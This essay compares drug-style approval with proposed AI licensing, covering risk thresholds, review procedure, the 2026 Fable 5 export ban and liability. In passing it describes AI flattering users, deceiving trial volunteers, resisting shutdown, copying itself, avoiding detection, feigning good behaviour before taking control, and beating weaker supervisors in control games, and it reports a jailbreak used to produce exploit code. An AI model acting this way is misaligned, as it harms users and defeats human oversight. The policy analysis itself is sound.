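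Even then, somebody has to decide which catastrophes are credible enough to count. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the American government's AI Action Plan, thinks extinction has not yet met that standard. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by the podcaster Liron Shapira, Ball said he had seen no persuasive account of how AI would cause extinction, though he did not rule it out. He agreed that lawsuits are a poor answer to extreme risks, because the damages could exceed everything a company owns. He and Tegmark differ mainly over how much evidence should justify a large new regulator. The break-even formula cannot settle that disagreement, but using it would require both of them to state their assumptions.

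### The limits that nuclear regulators use

A risk threshold is the highest probability of a harm at which an activity is still allowed. Tegmark told Shapira's audience that AI regulation should work like nuclear regulation. He said a nuclear company must show by calculation that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years before it may start building a reactor. The American regulator does use a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core, but as a guide to its decisions rather than a legal limit that each plant must prove it meets.

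In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set broad safety goals. One was that, for a person living near a reactor, the risk of dying soon after a nuclear accident should be no more than a thousandth of the risk of dying in all other accidents, or about 1 in 2 million a year. It set a similar goal for cancer deaths.

These goals are hard to apply to extinction. A 1 in 2 million yearly chance that everybody dies would meet the 1986 goal for each individual, yet it amounts to an average of 4,000 deaths a year, and the deaths would all happen at once. British safety officials, who take a stricter approach to large accidents, consider it intolerable for an industrial site to have more than a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of killing 50 or more people. If the acceptable probability fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 8 billion people would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. The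 two limits differ by a factor of 400,000, and nobody designed either approach for extinction.

Proposals for AI lie between those extremes. Stuart Russell has suggested in interviews that developers should keep the risk of extinction below about 1 in 100 million a year. Tegmark prefers to start with an estimate instead of a limit. In 2025, he and three students proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a very powerful AI will escape human control. They named it after the physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the first atomic bomb. Compton later recalled that he would have stopped the project if the chance of the bomb destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million.

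Tegmark put the Compton constant above 90 per cent for a race to build superhuman AI. He and his students had studied games in which a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one. When the stronger system could beat the weaker one about ten times out of eleven, the supervisor succeeded about half the time in one of the four games and roughly 10 to 14 per cent of the time in the other three. Such games can show which methods of supervision hold up better, but how far the results apply to the real world depends on how well the games imitate it. Compton's colleagues, by contrast, could use measurements of a known nuclear reaction to calculate whether it could spread through the air.

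In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend a more modest use for such limits. They think companies should decide what probability of each kind of harm they will accept, and use that to set capability thresholds. Day-to-day decisions would depend mainly on the capability thresholds, because people can measure what a model does more reliably than they can estimate the chance of a disaster. Risk estimates could play a more direct role if they improve. The arrangement is practical, but setting the capability thresholds still requires an uncertain estimate of how much a given ability adds to the risk.

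A developer would have to show that its model meets the limit, whoever sets it. A nuclear operator making this case for a reactor begins by listing events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. For each event, its engineers work out which safety systems would have to fail before the core melted. They use the records of similar pumps, valves and generators to estimate how often those systems fail, and combine the figures. The regulator's specialists then check the work.

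Nuclear engineers learned to distrust their risk estimates. An official American study in 1975 concluded that serious reactor accidents were extremely unlikely. Three years later, a review panel found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the regulator withdrew its support for the study's summary. The Three Mile Island accident followed in March. Counting that reactor, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, at least five power reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 years of combined operation. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, worse than the benchmark of one in 10,000, although several of these reactors were old designs. Engineers used each accident to correct their estimates.

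AI developers have no records of failed parts from which to estimate the risk of extinction, and no equivalent of a reactor meltdown from which to correct their estimates. Ball told Shapira that aviation regulators ask manufacturers for positive evidence about an aircraft's parts, such as whether the turbine blades meet a standard for their chemistry, rather than proof that the aircraft will never crash. He doubts that anyone could list equivalent requirements for a system as general as a frontier model. Tegmark replied that the government need only set the acceptable risk, and could let each company decide how to show that it meets the limit.

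That answer works if there is some way to show that a model meets the limit. Testing alone would not be enough, since by the rule of three, supporting a limit of 1 in 100 million would take 300 million independent trials without a failure. Independent experts could check a developer's reasoning, but they would have no better data than the developer has. For now, a developer could credibly show that it meets Russell's limit only if its model is plainly too weak to cause the catastrophe.

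## How the review is run, and what happens if nobody decides

Once a regulator has decided how much risk to accept, it still needs a procedure for applying that limit. Someone has to review the evidence by a deadline, and the law has to specify whether the developer may release the model in the meantime. Drug law has developed detailed rules on this over almost ninety years, but the American government had hardly any for AI models when it began holding them back in 2026.

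### From the file to the decision

When the firm submits its application for our blood-pressure pill, FDA staff first take sixty days to check that the file is complete enough to review. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the agency then aims to decide within ten months, or within six if the drug has priority because it could greatly improve treatment of a serious disease. The agency aims to meet these targets for 90 per cent of applications.

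Companies pay for much of the work. In the late 1980s a review typically took more than two years, and in 1992 Congress let the FDA charge fees in return for faster decisions. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year, whether or not the drug won approval. The arrangement sped up reviews but may have made some worse. Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the agency approved in the last two months before a deadline had serious safety problems more often than other drugs. FDA economists disputed the figures.

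In difficult cases the agency can consult a committee of outside experts, who usually meet in public and vote. It doesn't have to follow their advice. In November 2020, ten of eleven advisers rejected the main evidence for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following June, and three advisers resigned. Because the meeting had been public, people could see that the agency had overruled its advisers.

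The firm knows roughly what it has to prove, because the law requires well-controlled studies and the FDA publishes guidance on how to run them for particular diseases. If the agency rejects the pill, it sends a letter listing the faults in the application. The firm can then fix them and apply again, appeal to more senior officials, or ask for a formal hearing and, if it loses, go to a federal court.

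### When silence means yes

The law also has to set what happens if officials do nothing. Under the 1938 Act, a firm could start selling a new drug sixty days after applying unless the FDA objected or extended the period to as many as 180 days. Frances Kelsey had sixty days to deal with the thalidomide application. She stopped the countdown by telling Richardson-Merrell that its application was incomplete, but each new batch of material started another sixty days. If she had done nothing, the firm could have legally sold thalidomide across the United States before the end of 1960.

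The 1962 amendments reversed this default. A drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it, even if the agency misses its deadline. Human trials still follow the older pattern, and a firm may begin one if the FDA doesn't object within thirty days of receiving the plan. This rule is easier to defend for trials than for sales, because a first trial exposes a few dozen volunteers and the agency can halt it at any time.

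Congress made the same switch for industrial chemicals in 2016. Manufacturers had been free to start making a new chemical ninety days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency, unless the agency stepped in. The new law made them wait for a decision. Congress's auditors later found that from 2017 to 2022 the agency finished fewer than one review in ten within the ninety days. A rule that blocks a product until the regulator approves it protects the public even when the regulator is overworked, but it can leave companies waiting a long time.

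Whether a missed deadline should count as approval or refusal depends on which would lose more. As before, let B be the benefit of a safe product and L the loss from a harmful one. Suppose that finishing the review would lower the chance of harm by r, and that waiting for it would lose a twentieth of the benefit. Releasing the product unreviewed then loses about rL on average, and holding it back loses 0.05B. If L equals B for a drug and the review would lower the risk by 2 percentage points, release loses only 0.02B, so a missed deadline should count as approval. These figures are invented. In the earlier example of a year's delay to an AI model, L was 1,000 times B, so a missed deadline should count as refusal if the review would lower the risk by more than 1 in 20,000.

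The most demanding AI proposals, including Salvador's plan and the Ada Lovelace Institute's call for approval before release, follow the 1962 drug rule, under which a developer can't proceed until regulators approve. The institute's proposal that developers report large training runs is weaker than even the 1938 rule, which let officials object.

If a model cannot be released without approval, developers need some protection against officials who never answer. User fees pay for enough reviewers, and a regulator that misses a deadline could have to refund the fee or explain the delay to a court. Either penalty would push the regulator to decide, but would not allow an unreviewed model to be released.

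### An order that denied any power to refuse

In May 2026, Kevin Hassett compared future AI models to FDA drugs, and the comparison soon met opposition inside and outside the White House. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May, with heads of AI companies present, but postponed the signing that day because the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026), citing press reports, says that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had all spoken to Trump in the hours before the postponement.

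The draft was much milder than Hassett had suggested. Developers could have voluntarily given the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before release, and a clause ruled out reading the order as allowing mandatory licensing. Trump signed a very similar text on 2 June. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the main change was to cut the 90 days to 30.

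The order, published in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells officials to develop classified tests of how well models can attack computers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to thirty days before they release it to "other trusted partners". Those partners may get the model well before the public does.

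Section 3 says that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. But section 5 leaves intact every power that agencies already have under other laws, and adds that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A developer could therefore not rely on section 3's statement if some other law allowed the government to stop a release.

The order's threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that resisted being switched off but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* also expresses doubt that the order will change much, because the main developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release.

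### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for a small group of partners to use in defending computer systems. At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both versions to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

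The dispute began when researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports Sacks as saying that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) calls the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company later gave the exploit task to eight other models, some of them much weaker, and all eight could do it. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the result raises the question, which the government had not publicly answered, of whether a model has to be safe or merely no more dangerous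 than what people can already use.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

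Neither fits well. The regulation concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered foreigners everywhere. Fable's users also receive only its answers, not the model itself, and the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the reply that foreign laboratories could copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, but notes that the department's rules do not usually treat such a theoretical route as a transfer. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

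The standard was harder to find than the legal basis. Anthropic said that the letter did not explain the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent twelve questions to Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked, among other things, what evidence supported the order, whether the department had judged other models by the same standard, what would persuade it to restore access, and who would decide. An applicant to the FDA could look up the answers to most such questions before filing.

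Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocked more programming requests that were harmless. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. DW reports that he lifted them after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* quotes a post in which he said that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order stating that it did not create any such approval.

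In effect, the letter had moved Fable overnight from the 1938 default to the 1962 one. Anthropic could sell the model until 12 June because nobody had objected, but after that it needed approval first. The company had none of the protections that drug firms have under the 1962 default, such as a published standard or a target date for the decision.

### OpenAI waits for approval

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready on 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had shown the government its plans and what the models could do. At the government's request, it first released them only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, go further and report that the government had to clear each customer. The June order had allowed sixty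 days to design the voluntary framework, so this review did not yet have one to follow.

OpenAI cited no legal order and described its cooperation as voluntary. It could presumably have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It published its own evidence that the strongest model, Sol, had found flaws in two web browsers but had not turned them into a complete working attack. This put Sol below the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, though the government had not said whether it used that level. OpenAI also said such a process should not become the long-term default. Sol went on general release on 9 July, after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026).

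### Too much power and too little

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, opposes drug-style approval for AI but argues that the system of June 2026 was in some ways worse. Nobody outside the government knew what had made the models too dangerous to release, or what later made them safe enough. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, called the system an "informal" licensing regime. Cato fears that officials could use it to punish companies they dislike. That fear had some basis in Anthropic's case, since the company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over an earlier blacklisting, and Rozenshtein reports that the defence secretary publicly celebrated the export order.

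Formal procedure doesn't keep politics out of drug regulation either. In 2011 the FDA was ready to let girls of any age buy a morning-after pill without a prescription, but the health secretary overruled it. The agency's scientific findings were on record, though, and in 2013 a federal judge relied on them to strike down her decision as arbitrary. In Anthropic's case, a court would have had much less on record to rely on.

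Other critics thought the June order was too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders said it was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, argued that companies can't be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily, according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. A developer that expects to fail a voluntary review has a reason to skip it.

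These complaints are consistent because they concern different powers. The order provides for tests but gives nobody a veto, while the export letter was a veto that did not depend on any set tests. Approval regulation, as Carpenter and Ezell describe it, needs tests and a veto together, so neither measure qualifies. The combination of the two measures was bad for both safety and fairness, because a careful developer could not find out what evidence to prepare, while a reckless one could release its model and hope that officials would not use the export laws. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a clear and transparent process.

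A regulator can publish what an applicant must prove, and how convincingly, without publishing the test questions. If developers know the exact questions, they can train a model to pass them, which is a good reason to keep the NSA's tests secret. Anthropic has begun drafting one such standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. That would have been useful in June, but it only covers people misusing a model, and nobody has a comparable scale for a model that acts against its developer.

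### Ten months against seven weeks

The FDA's timetable would be slow for the AI industry. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single capability index, and the median model to reach first place on it stays there for about seven weeks. At that rate, the top model would change about six times during a ten-month review and three or four times during a six-month priority review.

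If all developers wait ten months, their models reach the market in the same order as before, only later, so not every model would be obsolete when it was approved. But the public would miss the models' benefits in the meantime, and American companies could lose ground to foreign ones that don't have to wait. The regulator would also have about six successive leading models under review at once, along with many lesser ones. Unless the law also covered internal deployment, each developer could spend ten months using a better model than anyone outside the company could buy.

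A thirty-day window fits the industry's pace better, but it limits what reviewers can do. They would have time to repeat the developer's tests and attack its safeguards, which is roughly what CAISI did for Fable, but not to repeat Hong and colleagues' eight-week laboratory trial. A month might also have been too short for Apollo Research to reach a view on Claude Opus 4.6.

Reviewers can save time by starting earlier. In December 2020 the FDA authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine for emergency use three weeks after the application, partly because the emergency standard was lower than the one for full approval, and partly because the agency's staff had been advising the manufacturers and following the trials for months. Salvador's inspectors, who would follow an AI model throughout its training, could shorten its final review in the same way.

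That helps when the necessary tests exist and only take time to run. For existential harm, nobody yet knows how to produce some of the evidence, and a regulator that refuses approval by default might have to hold a model for years. Critics see this as proof that approval cannot work for AI. Supporters can answer that the seven weeks result from the race between companies, and that a regulator need not let that race set the deadline for deciding whether a model is safe.

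### Who can afford to apply

The cost of a review might matter less to the leading developers than the delay. A fee as high as the FDA's would add about 3 per cent to the cost of a $150 million training run. Testing costs more, but these companies already do a lot of it. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one type of AI chip, which would cost more than $1.4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour.

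Review would be harder for smaller companies, because much of the cost is fixed. A $20 million review would equal 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, and 20 per cent for one that takes in $100 million. Large firms can also offer the government resources that small ones can't. As the dispute over Fable ended, Anthropic promised to provide staff to work beside the government's testers, dedicated research teams and a large amount of computing power. Small businesses would also be at a disadvantage as customers, since few are likely to be among the "trusted partners" who get early access to a restricted model.

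In May, the heads of two of the largest AI developers reportedly helped to stop even a voluntary order. That does not fit well with critics' conclusion that large AI companies will welcome an approval requirement as a way to keep out competitors, though some may. The FDA waives the fee for a small company's first application, and an AI regulator could do the same and run the standard tests itself. It shouldn't exempt small companies from the safety standard, though, because a catastrophe caused by a small company would be just as bad.

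Rivals can also abuse the process. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but it also develops its own AI models, and its report led to the withdrawal of a competing product. Nothing suggests that Amazon acted in bad faith, but drug companies have often petitioned the FDA with doubtful safety concerns about cheaper copies of their products. In 2007 Congress told the agency not to let such petitions delay an approval unless public health required it. Those petitions are at least public, so the company seeking approval can answer them.

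### The free-speech objection

Much of what an AI model produces is text, and American courts are deeply suspicious of any law that requires official permission to publish. Cato considers the risk of political retaliation especially high for a product people use to express themselves. Lennett reports that Adam Thierer fears control over the security of models could spread to their content. The customer suing over Fable also argues that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which another American law on foreign trade protects from government controls.

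Maryland used to require cinemas to get a state board's permission before showing a film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must, within a short, fixed time, either grant a licence or go to court and prove there that the law does not protect the film. Under the 1962 drug law, by contrast, the firm carries the burden of proof and the product stays off the market until officials approve it. If courts treated releasing a model like showing a film, they would probably reject a drug-style default.

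A 1999 export case came close to this question. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government said he needed an export licence. A federal appeals court ruled that the code was speech and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules, so the courts never settled the question.

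Supporters of approval can reply that a model is more than a publication. An agent that breaks into another company's computers is not expressing an opinion, and the law can restrict what it does without restricting what anyone says. The Supreme Court has let cities require permits for large gatherings in parks without the safeguards it demands of film censors, because those permits do not depend on what speakers plan to say. A law that tested whether a model can escape its developer's control would be much easier to defend in court than one that judged its answers about politics. Tests for help with biological weapons fall somewhere in between, because the dangerous product is information.

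One judge did allow censorship because of a possible catastrophe. In 1979 the American government asked a federal court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge granted a temporary ban, reasoning that wrongly refusing it could lead to nuclear war, whereas wrongly granting it would only limit the freedom to publish. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed much of the same information.

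## What can still be corrected after release

The FDA expects to learn more about a drug's dangers after approving it. Most trials that decide approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. Trials that small can miss rare injuries, and a six-month trial can't detect an injury that takes two years to develop. The agency accepts these gaps because it can usually warn doctors or withdraw the drug later. Whether an AI regulator could do the same depends on where the model is and how fast it does harm.

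### What the FDA finds out later

Downing, Shah and colleagues counted these later discoveries in a 2017 study in the medical journal JAMA (katheride reprints the abstract in *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*). The researchers followed all 222 new drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of almost twelve years, and found a new safety problem with 71 of them (32 per cent). In half of these cases, the first problem emerged more than four years after approval. The FDA responded 61 times with a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a drug's label, and 59 times with a public notice. Only three drugs left the market, so the FDA nearly always corrected an approval by telling doctors to use the drug more carefully.

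Problems were about twice as common among drugs that the FDA approved close to a deadline, which supports the disputed finding by Carpenter and two colleagues about rushed reviews. They were also about twice as common after accelerated approval, which lets promising drugs for serious diseases reach patients on weaker evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 such cancer drugs later needed a safety action, though that count includes milder label changes that Downing's team left out. Accepting weaker evidence at first makes sense only if the regulator can still act on what it learns later.

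The FDA can be slow to act after it approves a drug. Merck launched the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, described the case to the Senate Finance Committee in his *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*. One trial before approval had found a nearly sevenfold increase in heart attacks, but the label did not mention them. In November 2000 another trial found five times as many heart attacks with high-dose Vioxx as with naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck replied that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA changed the label about eighteen months later but did not put the risk under "Warnings", and doctors kept prescribing the high dose as often as before. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004 (Los Angeles Times, 2005).

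Graham estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, and that 30 to 40 per cent of the victims had died. That implies roughly 26,000 to 56,000 deaths. Mayor (2005) reports in *Rofecoxib caused excess heart disease* that the study Graham later published in the Lancet gave almost the same range of cases. Both ranges assume that ordinary patients faced the same added risk as people in Merck's trials. An earlier version of the study estimated nearly 28,000 cases, a figure Graham called extremely conservative.

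The toll grew so large partly because heart attacks are common. When an elderly patient has one, the doctor has no reason to suspect a painkiller, and only a comparison of large groups can show the excess. Graham spent nearly three years making that comparison with the health insurer Kaiser Permanente. He also blamed the FDA's organisation, because the same office that had approved a drug decided whether to act against it. In his view, that office treated a drug as safe until somebody showed with 95 per cent certainty that it was not. If he was right, the burden of proof shifted from Merck to its critics once the drug was approved.

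Many firms have also been slow to finish the studies they owe the FDA after approval. Moore and Furberg (2014), in *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, examined the drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, firms had fulfilled 26 of their 85 study commitments, according to Carpenter and Ezell. The record may have improved. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, reports that firms had completed 76 of 88 follow-up trials for drugs approved between 2016 and 2023. A quarter of the completed safety trials remained unpublished. The newer count covers only trials, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

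Before approval, a firm loses sales for every month it delays a study. Afterwards it may lose nothing by waiting, and the results could hurt its sales. An AI regulator that approved a model on condition that the developer studied it later would have the same problem, and the leading model might change several times before the developer finished the study.

### Which models a developer can recall

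The FDA can correct a mistake if the harm appears gradually, somebody can trace it to the drug, and the firm can withdraw the drug. Compensation also requires that the victims or their families survive to claim it. The table applies these conditions to four AI cases.

| | Gradual harm | Traceable cause | Product can be withdrawn | Survivors to compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model hosted by its developer | Usually | Yes, with good records | Yes | Yes |
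| Released weights | Often | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Model that has copied itself | Possibly | With difficulty | Only by finding every copy | Probably |
| Sudden global catastrophe | No | Too late to help | Too late to help | Few or none |

A developer can recall a model that runs only on its own computers, and can do it faster than any drug company can recall a drug. In 1937 the FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to track down shipments of Elixir Sulfanilamide, as *Certified Safe* recounts. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every user on less than ninety minutes' notice. Recall also works for milder faults. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse bad decisions. Users complained at once, and OpenAI began restoring the older version within days.

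Fast Company's *You can't recall AI like a defective drug* is wrong, if its title is taken literally, about hosted models, which can be switched off. But the article points out that competitors can copy some of a hosted model's abilities by training on its answers. Anthropic said in early 2026 that three Chinese companies had used 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to do this. Switching Claude off would not remove what those companies' models had learned. A model that hospitals and power companies depended on would also be harder to switch off, because doing so could hurt people.

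Model weights are hard to recall once released. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people had already made copies. Patients who keep a recalled drug at home eventually use it up or throw it away, but a file of weights never runs out. A regulator could still order websites to delete the file and forbid companies to use it, which would stop most casual users but few criminals.

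Once a model's weights are released, it can't be recalled, so people would have to protect themselves from it in other ways. If it helped beginners make viruses, firms that sell custom DNA could screen their orders more strictly. If it found flaws in software, programmers could repair them. These measures could be enough for harm that spreads slowly. A regulator could also require developers to host a model for some months before releasing its weights, so that the most common problems would appear while the model could still be recalled.

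A model that had copied itself onto other people's computers would be harder to stop, because it might also try to avoid detection. The nearest precedent is a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself. The Conficker worm infected millions of machines from late 2008. An alliance of companies and researchers cut off the internet addresses that its makers used to control it, but years later it was still on hundreds of thousands of machines. Conficker could run on ordinary office computers, whereas a frontier model needs expensive chips, most of them in data centres whose owners might notice the missing capacity. That would help searchers only if they knew what they were looking for, and OpenAI took a week to work out that the agents that had broken into Hugging Face were its own.

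Carpenter and Ezell give harms that can spread from place to place as one reason drug-style approval fits AI badly. A drug injures more people only as doctors prescribe it to more people. Suppose instead that a harm doubles every day and officials notice it at 100 victims. If they need ten days to trace and stop it, there will be about 100,000 victims. If they need 27 days, the number will exceed the world's population. These figures are invented, and no real harm would double so steadily, but they show that a recall power is only useful if people can act faster than the harm grows. A sudden global catastrophe would leave no time to act, even if the developer hosted the model and could shut it off.

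### Charging for a disaster that did not happen

Drug companies also face lawsuits. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the claims over Vioxx. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) argue in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* that liability should be the main way to regulate AI, and that it would push firms to know what data went into their systems and how to retrain them after a breach of the law. Liability also means officials don't have to list every harm in advance, and it suits harms such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, where a living victim can sue a solvent company.

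Legal liability fails for existential harm because no court or plaintiff would be left. It is also weaker for disasters far short of extinction. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in Noema that once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no further financial reason to care how much worse it gets. A company worth $500 billion loses everything whether it causes $500 billion of damage or a hundred times as much. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, American law also usually makes victims prove that the company was negligent, which would be hard when nobody knows what a careful developer would have done.

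In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for such risks in smaller cases that do reach court. They would be liable even if they had taken care, and would owe punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss. The punitive damages would reflect how much worse the accident could have been.

In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a trial of a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. In a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI that adds numbers to the example, a hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe that would have cost $1 trillion on average. The expected cost was 0.002 × $1 trillion,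 or $2 billion. Divided among the hundred victims, this gives each of them $20 million on top of the $100,000.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula for one plaintiff's share:

S = N × (Cp/Ct) × (Ep/Ea).

N is the expected cost of the uninsurable risk, here $2 billion. Cp is the plaintiff's own loss, and Ct is the total expected harm for which victims could realistically collect compensation. In this example, Cp/Ct is 1/100. Ep measures how far preventing this kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only 10 per cent. Ea is the average Ep across all the injuries. Someone hurt by an ordinary dosing error, with an Ep of 0.2 against an average of 1, would get about $4 million instead of $20 million. The adjustment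 is meant to stop developers from spending money on preventing harmless accidents.

Weil thinks the main advantage of liability over approval is that it leaves companies to find out how to make a model safe. He told AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that nobody in government knows which steps would work, and that even the leading companies don't know. If a developer thought that release carried a one in a million chance of extinction, Weil would want it to wait until better safety tools were available. Juries would hear competing experts and could use tests of what the model was able and inclined to do. He argues that their estimates could be rough as long as they were not consistently too high or too low.

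American courts would probably resist such awards. Punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a punitive award of $145 million to a couple who had received $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. In Weil's example, the award is 200 times the compensation. The researcher Cristian Trout adds in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that it may be hard to match smaller accidents with the larger risks, and that a company might benefit more from spending on good lawyers than on safety work.

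Damages for extinction risk could also exceed what a developer can pay. If the lives of everyone alive are valued at $80 quadrillion, the damages for a one in a million risk of extinction would be $80 billion. A company worth $500 billion could pay for a risk of at most about 1 in 160,000. Damages for a larger risk would bankrupt it, which is the problem Weil set out to solve. The accident that leads to the lawsuit may also never happen. If the drug-trial accident had a 1 in 10 chance of happening, the jury would have to award $20 billion for the developer's expected damages to be $2 billion.

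Weil acknowledges, in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce a warning first. A developer that prevented every small accident would face no lawsuits, however dangerous its model remained. If an agent behaved well while it waited for a chance to take control, its developer would therefore pay no damages while it waited.

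### Compulsory insurance

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposes requiring frontier AI developers to insure against any event that causes a catastrophic loss or easily could have, following the model of American nuclear power. Since 1957, American law has required reactor owners to insure against accidents in return for a cap on their liability. Each owner now buys about $500 million of private cover, and all of them share the cost of a larger accident, up to a total of about $16 billion. Harvard College (2026), announcing a talk by Weil, describes a similar insurance requirement for AI developers that would grow with a model's dangerous capabilities.

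Insurance would make sure that some money was available for victims. Trout also expects insurers to act somewhat like regulators, since they would lose money on accidents. They would study the risks, inspect developers and charge careless ones more. They could also correct a bias in who releases dangerous models. If several companies estimate a model's danger, the most optimistic one is the most likely to release it, and it has probably underestimated the danger. An insurer with its own estimate could set that company's premium high enough to discourage the release.

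But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to set prices, and their own losses are limited. Weil told AXRP that policies tend to cap payouts at about $10 billion, enough to cover roughly 1,000 deaths. For a 1 in 2,000 chance of extinction, an insurer with that cap would add at most $5 million to the premium ($10 billion divided by 2,000), while the expected loss to the world is $40 trillion. Even $5 million is an overestimate, since an insurer need not set money aside for claims that nobody will be alive to make.

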